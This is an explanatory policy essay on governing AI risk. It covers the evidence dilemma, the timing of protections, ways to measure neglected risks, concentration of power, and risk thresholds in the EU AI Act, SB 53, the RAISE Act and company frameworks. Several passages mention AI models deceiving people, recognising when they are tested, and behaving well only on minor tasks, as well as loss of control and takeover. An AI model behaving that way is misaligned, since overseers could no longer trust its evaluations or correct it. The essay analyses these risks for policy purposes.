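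### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to act on AI risks face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. If governments act too early, they may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) says that by the time the evidence for a decision exists, it may be too late to make that decision. The panel has 40 members from every region, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

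It is easy to act too early or to wait too long. A government that had regulated AI models only by the computing power used in their initial training would have missed a growing share of what makes them dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements have increasingly come from techniques applied after that stage. Waiting for proof can be worse. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release instead of waiting until somebody had tried.

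The start-date formula shows when a government faces the dilemma. If good evidence will arrive in 2028 and the latest useful start is 2030, the government can wait for the evidence. If the latest useful start is 2027, it has to decide on incomplete evidence, even if it calls for more research.

Governments can get some of the evidence earlier, though. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that the predictions prompted people to look for it. The paper argues that governments should actively seek information about AI risks, since a lack of "enough" evidence can otherwise become a reason for endless delay. The UN panel adds that AI developers control much of the information about their own systems, and that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. It recommends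 continuing to measure how systems behave after release, and considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

Another response is to agree now on what to do if particular evidence appears. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, describes early warning systems that trigger specific protections when new evidence of a risk emerges. These systems work only if the protections can be built in the time between the warning and the harm. A company that had started a one-year security overhaul in response to AISI's April result would have been about seven months into the work when a model broke into the hardened network.

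The same edition mentions a stricter approach, in which developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. This avoids exposing the public to a model while researchers look for proof that it is dangerous. It may also delay useful models, particularly while safety tests are as unreliable as the UN panel describes.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while the UN panel arranges its findings by subject. Neither ranks the risks, most likely because of its role. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A ranking would have to compare deaths with lost jobs or lost rights, which requires value judgements on which their sponsoring governments disagree. The evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues have solid data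 on some risks but must rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for others.

Even so, these reports are selective about what they cover. Bengio and colleagues left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had included, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They chose this focus because those risks are more uncertain and other bodies cover the rest, so the omission doesn't imply that bias matters less. The UN panel says only that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" issues.

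UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the panel, telling governments at the report's launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That political conclusion is reasonable for protections that take years to build, but the panel's evidence alone doesn't establish it for every risk.

### The case for leaving distant risks until later

Waiting is sometimes the right choice. In ten years, people will know more about which dangers are real, and may have more money and better tools to deal with them. Work done too early can be wasted on a danger that never appears, or on a kind of AI system that nobody uses any more.

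Suppose a foundation has $10 million to prevent a harm expected at the end of 2040. The harm could happen in two equally likely ways, and protection against one is useless against the other. If the foundation spends the money now, it has a 50% chance of choosing the right protection. If it waits five years, researchers will know which protection is needed, and at 5% interest the money will have grown to about $12.8 million. If the protection takes five years to build, waiting is clearly better, because the foundation can start at the end of 2031 and finish in 2036, with four years to spare.

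But if the protection takes 12 years, work must start by the end of 2028 to finish in time. A foundation that waits until 2031 will know exactly what to build, but it will finish three years too late. This is true however much moral weight one gives to future people.

As with delaying the release of model weights, waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime, which won't happen if every funder is waiting for the answer. So it is usually a mistake to postpone research into how a harm might happen, even when building protection against it can wait.

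Having more money later helps only if money can make the work go faster. Doubling a government's budget can pay for twice as many engineers, but it can't get a treaty through fifty parliaments in half the time. Political resources may even shrink, since a company that would accept inspections today might be powerful enough to refuse them in ten years.

AI itself could be one of the better tools for controlling superintelligence. According to Patel, part of the hope is that AI systems will work out how to do it during a period of very rapid progress. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of success. Relying on AI systems for this means trusting them to work out how to make AI trustworthy, with little time to check their answers, so it would be unwise to postpone other work on the problem in the hope that they will solve it.

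Often the best plan is to start the slow parts of a project first and leave the rest until later. Governments that wanted a weapons inspectorate could begin negotiating access and training inspectors now, and choose the equipment once they knew what AI-run factories looked like. This would preserve the option of acting before it was too late, and would waste some salaries and diplomats' time if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

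## How to tell that a risk is underappreciated

Funders need to know whether anyone is already working on a risk, as well as when that work must begin. A risk is underappreciated if it gets less attention than its stakes warrant, but nobody can check whether that is true without knowing whose attention is meant. For example, every specialist may worry about a risk that no law addresses, and a risk that newspapers cover heavily may have hardly any scientists studying it.

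Researchers can measure how underappreciated a risk is in at least three ways. They can compare a panel's concern about the risk with its ratings of the risk's severity, ask specialists what they would fund more, or count the papers, news stories and laws that deal with the risk. These methods cover different groups of people, so two of them can give different results for the same risk without either being wrong.

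### Concern compared with severity

The 2025 Delphi study allows the first comparison because its experts rated the severity of risks and also named their top three concerns. If a risk ranks higher for severity than for concern, the panel may be paying it too little attention. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity, so these experts can hardly have overlooked it.

According to Saeri and colleagues, the five most common concerns were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Two of the five most severe risks, competitive dynamics and false information, are missing from that list, which makes them the best candidates for underappreciated risks on this measure.

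Neither is a convincing one. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, tells Burnham that competition between AI developers is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". An expert who fears that a race between companies will put cyberweapons in the wrong hands might well choose "weapons and cyberattacks" as a top concern and leave competition out.

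In the study, false information means falsehoods that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate propaganda counts as disinformation and influence, and the breakdown of a shared reality is a separate entry. Both of those risks made the top five. With only three choices, someone worried about AI and truth had good reason to pick one of them instead of false information.

The comparison also uses different groups of people. Only the 68 experts who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics rated its severity, but all 272 could choose it as a concern. If the other 204 worry less because they know less, the risk is underappreciated, but only by non-specialists. Comparing both answers from the 68 would be a fairer test.

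Even then, the result would only describe what a panel worries about, and experts can be very worried about a risk that none of them works on.

### What specialists would fund

In the February 2026 survey, 59 safety leaders rated whether people who work on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each of several risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

The clearest result was for AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more or much more effort on it, and the mean answer was +0.78. The mean for misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, was −0.14, meaning that the leaders leaned slightly towards less effort on average.

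The question was about the next dollar or researcher, so a leader who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger could still answer "less" if plenty of people already work on it. That makes the question a better test of neglect than one about severity.

But the answers also depend on beliefs unrelated to neglect. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Leaders who expected it by 2032 leaned towards wanting more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards wanting less. Both groups were judging the same field with the same staff, so they probably disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive or how large it was, rather than about how many people were working on it.

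The wording was also ambiguous. Some leaders may have wanted more money for every risk, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more money for one risk means less for another. The published averages combine both kinds of answer.

One critic made the more basic objection that the organisers had invited people who largely share one outlook, polled them, and presented the result as the views of leaders in AI safety. The organisers' reading list also included memos in which prominent members of that circle argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that the memos did influence the poll, but less than the critic implied, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them, and attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were most prominent.

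This reply addresses the memos but not the invitations, since people from one circle can share a view without reading anything beforehand. The survey is good evidence that this circle thinks it has neglected human takeover, but weak evidence that anyone else has neglected it.

Whether a risk is underappreciated also depends on who else is working on it, since a community can sensibly ignore a large risk that somebody else is dealing with. One respondent wanted the existential-risk community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to handle it, and more on authoritarian takeover because those agencies might cause it.

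### Counting papers, news stories and laws

Spending and staffing would be the most direct measures of neglect, but companies rarely publish safety budgets for individual risks, so researchers often count documents instead.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for words linked to different harms. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, over 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only 10 with harm to users' thinking or mental health. Two of those 10 were about addiction to AI systems, and none were about deskilling, where people lose abilities because they let AI do the work.

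By this count, overreliance looks badly neglected, although the Delphi experts worried about it more than their severity ratings implied. Both findings can be right, because the conference count covers computer scientists, and psychologists and education researchers publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that deskilling and addiction have received considerable attention from other academics and the media.

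It is less clear how much attention the media gave them. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), two researchers labelled a sample of news coverage by hand. Only 0.9% of it was about overreliance, compared with 3.6% for existential risks and 13.2% for economic ones. The sample is at least two years old, and journalists may have become more interested since.

The categories can also hide existing work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI papers from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,272 papers (20%) and 438 of the universities' 3,140 (14%). The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and gave little priority to harms that appear after release. However, the paper classed several studies of flattering and persuasive chatbots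 under alignment and other headings, although they are also relevant to overreliance. It had to list them separately to make them visible.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured government attention using 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that Congress never passed. An AI model scored how fully each document covered each of the 24 risks in the MIT list. Security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance received the most attention. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort and risks from many AI systems interacting received very little. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described any countermeasures in detail.

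Hung and colleagues also tried to measure the shortfall directly, by industry. The Delphi experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. If *v* is that rating and *s* is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector, then:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v - 1}{4} - s$$

Suppose experts rate healthcare's vulnerability to a risk at 4, which rescales to 0.75, and 20% of the documents on that risk mention healthcare. The gap is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The gap means little by itself, because vulnerability ratings and document shares measure different things and most gaps are positive whatever governments do. It is useful only for comparing sectors. A sector's overall score is less useful even for that, because it averages the squared gaps. Squaring removes the minus signs, so too much attention raises the score just as too little does.

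Finance and healthcare stood out as vulnerable sectors that got comparatively little attention. But the collection leaves out most laws that aren't specific to AI, and banks and hospitals were heavily regulated long before AI rules existed. A bank that loses customers' money through a faulty AI system still has to answer to its regulator. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the gaps they found as places to investigate, not as proof that protection is missing.

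### Who gets hurt and who could prevent it

One likely reason a risk gets too little attention is that the people it would hurt are not the people who could prevent it. Counts of documents can't reveal this cause. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Responsibility combined whether a group ought to act, whether it could, and how far it caused the harm.

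On nearly every risk, the median vulnerability rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for people who use AI and for people whom AI affects indirectly. Companies that build general-purpose models mostly scored 3 or 4. Those companies, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, had the highest responsibility ratings, usually 4 or 5. The affected public scored 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks.

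An invented example shows how this can lead to neglect. A company could spend $10 million on safeguards that would prevent $100 million of expected harm. Of that harm, $95 million would fall on users and the public, and $5 million on the company through lost sales and lawsuits. The safeguards would leave everyone together $90 million better off, but the company would lose $5 million, so it has no financial reason to act. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Slattery says that competition gives laboratories and governments "limited incentives to slow down or invest sufficiently in safety".

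Air safety is not a neglected subject, even though airline passengers are also more exposed to crashes than the engineers who design aircraft. Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability give companies in such industries a reason to protect the people at risk. The company in the example would pay for the safeguards if courts held it liable for at least $10 million of the harm. Saeri and colleagues consider comparable arrangements for AI new or missing. They also warn that when several groups share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others, and that companies under competitive pressure may lobby governments for weaker rules.

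If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to neglect harms that don't drive customers away. Chalkidis and Søgaard found roughly that pattern in the technical documents for seven leading families of AI models. Developers widely discussed false answers and hate speech, but said little about deskilling and addiction. Users lose trust in a chatbot that invents facts, but keep paying for one they can't do without. However, the pattern would fit equally well if developers neglected harms that are hard to measure. Hate speech is visible in a single message, whereas dependence develops over months of conversations. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest both causes and say that their list of harms rests heavily on their own perception.

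An AI Risk Index may provide a better test of whether a risk is underappreciated. Burnham reports that Slattery is working on the index, which will compare what experts recommend with what developers, other companies and governments do.

### Is concentration of power still neglected?

Whether concentration of power is underappreciated depends heavily on whose attention one measures. The worry is that whoever owns or controls the most capable AI, whether a company, a government or a few people inside either, will gain so much wealth, military strength or political influence that nobody else can hold them to account. The danger would grow if AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

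| Whose attention | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts | Rank for concern, compared with severity | 2nd for concern, 4th for severity |
| Safety leaders | Wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover | 43 of 59 |
| Journalists | Share of the news sample about power structures or authoritarian use of AI | 3.5% |
| US federal authorities | Coverage of socioeconomic risks, the group that includes power centralisation | Low for most |

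The Delphi experts don't seem to underrate the risk of power centralisation. Their level of concern about it (23.5%) was 1.3 times its probability of causing a catastrophe under business as usual (18.0%). The ratio was about the same for weapons and cyberattacks, but only 1.0 for dangerous capabilities. If the panel is paying too little attention to one of these three risks, it is dangerous capabilities.

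The safety leaders, by contrast, thought their own community was doing too little. But the two surveys covered somewhat different risks. The safety leaders were answering a question about a takeover, while the Delphi category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried about a few technology companies growing very rich could choose it.

The documents are harder to interpret. In the news sample, stories about power structures and authoritarian uses of AI were together about as common as stories about existential risk. The result for federal documents combines six risks, including governance failure, which got plenty of attention. The group's low coverage therefore doesn't show how much coverage power centralisation got. Chalkidis and Søgaard left socioeconomic risks out of their search.

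One can reasonably argue that the risk is no longer neglected. It was the second most common concern in a panel of 272 experts. By February 2026, prominent people in AI safety were circulating memos about it, and other attendees at their summit upvoted them. A large majority in favour of doing more can be a sign that the neglect is already ending. Society also has protections against concentrated power that aren't specific to AI, such as elections, independent courts and competition law.

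But people can agree that a risk deserves more work without doing any of it. The summit's attendees broadly thought that AI safety was short of talented people more than money, so their agreement will change little until some of those people switch to working on the risk. Ten months have passed since the survey, and a new count of the staff working on the risk would be more informative than another vote.

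The experts also expected pragmatic mitigations to help less with power centralisation than with competitive dynamics. They thought mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 11% for power centralisation, and from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

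The usual problem of incentives is worse for concentration of power, because some of the companies and governments that experts hold responsible would gain from it, whereas with most risks they only escape much of the harm. AI safety leaders now discuss the risk, but companies and governments still have strong reasons to neglect it.

### Why neglect is not enough

A risk can be neglected because it is small. Suppose the invented country had a fourth risk, an AI recipe app expected to fatally poison one person over 20 years, and spent $10 a year on preventing it. The app would be the most neglected risk in the country, because it would get $10 per expected death, far less than the $500 for the dosing error. But removing it completely would save only one life, while removing even 1% of the risk of losing control would save 400.

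People may also have ignored a risk for good reasons, such as early studies that found little harm. A risk that already gets a lot of money may still deserve more if its stakes are large enough.

Overreliance is harder to judge than the recipe app. Only ten of the 18,000 papers cover it, but the Delphi experts ranked it 20th of 24 for severity, which could justify some of the neglect. Still, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations, and their severity scale may understate harms that build up slowly. The next few studies would be most useful if they measured how much ability people lose when they rely on AI, and whether they regain it when they stop.

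## The argument for separating high-stakes risks from manageable ones

A single ranking treats every risk as the same sort of problem and compares them by size, urgency or neglect. Many people who work on AI policy think a few risks belong on a separate list with stricter rules, because society couldn't learn to handle them through trial and error. On this view, a chatbot that gives bad legal advice and an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic need different kinds of regulation, wherever they rank.

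### The argument in five steps

1. Most harms from AI are bounded, and institutions learn from them.
2. A few possible harms would be so large or so permanent that no useful learning could follow.
3. Trial and error therefore fails for those few.
4. Governments and companies have to prevent them before anyone can prove that they will happen.
5. A single rule for all risks would regulate the ordinary ones too heavily or the extreme ones too lightly.

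Bostrom's *Existential Risks* makes the central point that trial and error can't work on a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has turned similar reasoning into policy proposals. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. For economic disruption, Anthropic proposed wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. The tests would come before any harm, while wage insurance pays people after they have lost income. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also doubts that governments can keep up with AI.

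### When institutions learn

Institutions learn quickly when the cause of a harm is obvious. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators mostly set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke licences, which helped make carelessness expensive for companies.

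Society has managed the harms of social media less well than those of cars. After a crash, investigators can usually establish which car failed, but it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. Suppose an algorithm raises the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 10.5%. Among 10 million teenage users, that is 50,000 extra cases, but doctors could not tell which patients they were. Society can also take decades to learn how to manage a technology's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when cars were new, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

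Institutions learn from a bounded harm only if someone can trace it to its cause and someone with power has a reason to act. Overreliance on AI may well meet neither condition.

The 2025 Delphi panel also gives some reason to doubt that ordinary harms stay bounded. It gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of reaching the top level of its severity scale by 2030, even with cost-effective measures in place. Some losses at that level are recoverable, but the estimates suggest that risks can't be sorted by name alone, for example by treating every privacy risk as minor.

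### What cost-effective measures might achieve

If a risk is manageable, sensible policies ought to reduce it. The Delphi study's second scenario, called pragmatic mitigations, is the best available evidence on this. It assumes that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. Mean severity fell for all 24, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of catastrophic harm, meaning over one million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or something the scale treats as equally bad, fell by very different amounts:

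| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

Two more risks stayed above 10% in the second scenario: environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. Misalignment and races between developers fell below 10%. Most supporters of a separate list would not expect this division, because those last two risks are among their main worries, while governments have regulated inequality and pollution for generations.

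A large fall does not show that competitive dynamics is the easiest risk to reduce. Saeri and colleagues give three reasons why a risk might fall a long way: measures against it may work well, some of them may already be under way, or the risk may have started high and had further to fall. If experts believed that good policy would halve every risk, one that started at 20% would fall by ten percentage points and one that started at 8% by four, even though both were equally tractable.

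Comparing the share of each risk removed, as in the last column, accounts for different starting levels but not for the vagueness of the scenario. The team kept the description short because it feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor people's answers. It accepts that experts may have imagined different policies, such as a treaty between the United States and China or a voluntary code. Different experts also rated different risks. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation started close together and ended four points apart. Differences in what the raters imagined could explain that gap, but starting levels can't.

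To measure tractability, researchers would have to name a specific intervention and its cost, then ask the same experts how much it would reduce each risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which interventions would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that question.

Even so, the experts' comments offer a plausible explanation. AI companies can build safeguards into their models, but inequality and power centralisation come from market structure, which a company's safety team can't change.

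Even a good estimate of tractability wouldn't show that a risk is manageable. A 7% chance of catastrophe within five years is large, and if the catastrophe were permanent, nobody could learn from it, however easy it would have been to prevent.

### Learning from smaller failures

Humanity would get no second attempt after extinction. Whether people can manage lesser disasters depends largely on whether smaller failures give useful warning first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important.

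This reassurance depends on the system behaving the same way when the stakes rise. Suppose an AI system completes 1,000 minor tasks without a serious failure. If those tasks are a fair sample, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the system can recognise minor tasks and behaves well for that reason, the 1,000 successes are almost no evidence of what it would do with real power.

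Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception. They consider this an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to also improve the detection of deception. They may be right, but the UN's scientific panel has reported that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. A good record in minor jobs is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an AI system than for a lift or a braking system.

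Trial and error can be safe in experiments. For example, a company can let a model attack a simulated network and learn from the result without hurting anyone. The claim that trial and error fails is therefore true of real-world disasters, but too strong if it also covers experiments.

### Acting before there is proof

*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that its true probability might be zero, and that research might be able to find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can establish whether one will break out in the next ten years.

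The distinction is real, but it is a weak argument against precautions. If an asteroid would kill a million people, a 2% chance of impact means 20,000 expected deaths, whether or not better telescopes could resolve the uncertainty. The distinction does affect the value of research, which is higher when research can give a definite answer. Waiting for that answer is sensible if it will come in time. The astronomers had seven years, but nobody knows how long researchers have to find out whether advanced AI systems would seek power, so governments face an acute form of the evidence dilemma.

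Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using probabilities to decide the matter, because forecasts of AI catastrophe are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. The public's estimates of extinction risk vary greatly with the answer format, which supports their view. But a government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it, and if it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were small or the remedies useless.

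Their objection from political principle is harder to answer. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many opponents of a 2024 California AI safety bill felt that the government was doing this. But the people who would die in a disaster haven't agreed to the risk either, and leaving them exposed also relies on a controversial belief, that the danger is slight. The principle supports mild and temporary precautions over severe and permanent ones, but it can't support having none.

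*Radical Optionality* takes a middle position, in which governments build the capacity to act under deep uncertainty without committing to one forecast. This keeps their options open, provided they build that capacity before they need it.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society better at withstanding shocks (resilience) over limiting who can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation). Nonproliferation measures include licences to build advanced models, export controls on chips and bans on publishing model weights.

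Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell whether it is helping to do harm. An attacker planning to steal an employee's password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email, but so might a marketing department. A model that refused both would frustrate the marketers, while the attacker could divide the work into innocent-looking requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against such attacks whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where people buy materials and order genetic sequences.

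They add that restrictions can hurt defenders. Google has used language models to find flaws in open-source software so that programmers can fix them. If developers trained their models to be useless at this, defenders would lose the tool, but a determined adversary could train its own model.

Nonproliferation would also be hard to maintain. Many organisations share their methods, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. If those controls succeeded, thousands of products would depend on a few models, and one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s through machines that ran Windows. The companies that owned those models would also become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, concentration of power, inequality and the erosion of democracy are far more important than a takeover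 by AI.

They therefore recommend measures that would help whichever view of AI's future is right, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection, accident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They also favour open models, though more cautiously, and say governments should be ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary regulation. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three features: whether it restricts people because of anticipated harm, whether it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the better its justification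 must be. They also want supporters to specify where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, approve every release or limit where researchers can travel. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, yet encryption later made online banking possible.

Much of this is persuasive about cyberattacks, but less so about harms that people can't repair. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a painful period in which 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Engineers fixed the software and restored the websites, but nobody could reverse the deaths from a similar period with engineered diseases. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves propose screening orders before anyone builds anything, which is also prevention without waiting for proof. On this risk,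 the two sides disagree more about where to put the prevention than about whether to have it.

Building resilience also takes time, and there may not be much of it. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that automated tools had been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years without causing a disaster. Six months later, models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. That network had no active defenders, but many of the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan want to protect also have few. The essay estimates that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. That could be enough time for a hospital to repair its most exposed systems if it had already planned the work, but the delay would otherwise help very little.

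Some critics reject the premise that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. It still agrees with some of the policy conclusions, because strong defences are even more necessary if AI is abnormal. A review in the law journal Jotwell argues that the case against emergency measures for superintelligence does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

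The biggest practical weakness of resilience is that it needs legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to do their jobs well. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and describe the US federal government as poor at this kind of coordination. Restrictions on five companies look attractive partly because they need less coordination.

Other industries use both approaches. An article in Lawfare points out that the US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies, and that rules also cover pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites. AI policy could similarly combine tests of the most capable models with better defences for everyone else.

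### Where laws and companies draw the line

Anyone who wants a separate list of high-stakes risks has to decide which risks go on it, and existing rules differ widely on this. The EU's AI Act sorts most systems by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, puts heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and requires only disclosure for some others. It also has a category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Narayanan and Kapoor think labelling whole fields as high-risk can be a mistake, because the same field can include both software that scans application forms and software that rejects applicants.

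Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that the US Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September, but that California, New York and Illinois had laws on the most advanced models. California's is SB 53 and New York's is the RAISE Act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the companies' own rules for dangerous abilities in AI models.

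| Rule | What puts a model or harm above the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | General-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53, 2025 | Model trained with over 10²⁶ operations; risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developer must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
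| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; New York has since moved the law closer to California's | Developer must have a safety plan and report incidents |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Stronger safeguards, before release or during development |
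| Anthropic, May 2025 version | Ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | Stronger security and protection against misuse |

Both companies have changed their safety rules since those versions, and Anthropic adopted a new policy in February 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected such revisions and suggested judging companies partly by how often they update their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

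The objection that no sharp line separates high-stakes risks from manageable ones is clearly correct. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets it at more than 50, and nothing about AI changed between the drafts that would explain the difference. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is 20,000 times California's.

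A line between high-stakes and manageable risks can be useful even if it doesn't mark a natural break. A town needs a speed limit, even though nothing special happens to a driver at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. A badly placed line does the most damage when it is the only one, so several steps with gradually stricter duties are usually better than a single cutoff. The EU's tiers and OpenAI's two levels, "High" and "Critical", both work roughly this way.

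The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the kinds of model behaviour the law covers: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of a developer or user. The law counts harm from a single incident, so a slow catastrophe made of many small harms would never cross its threshold, however large the total became. The number of operations used to train a model is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

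OpenAI's 2025 framework came closest to the reasoning behind a separate list of high-stakes risks. It reserved its strictest tracking for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

The state laws identify the extreme risks but mostly do not prevent them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes that new laws increasingly use companies' own frameworks to hold them accountable. A company with a vague framework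 can therefore be held accountable for little.

### How much risk other industries tolerate

Some industries define unacceptable risk by probability as well as size. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. That limit is equivalent to a chance of about 0.1% over five years.

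AI as a whole may be no more likely to kill dozens of people in one event than a large industry whose sites all meet the British limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9 experts implied a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is about 160 times the limit, but the limit applies to one site and the forecast covers all the AI in the world. If a country had 160 sites, each exactly at the limit of 0.1% over five years, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would be about 15% (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰).

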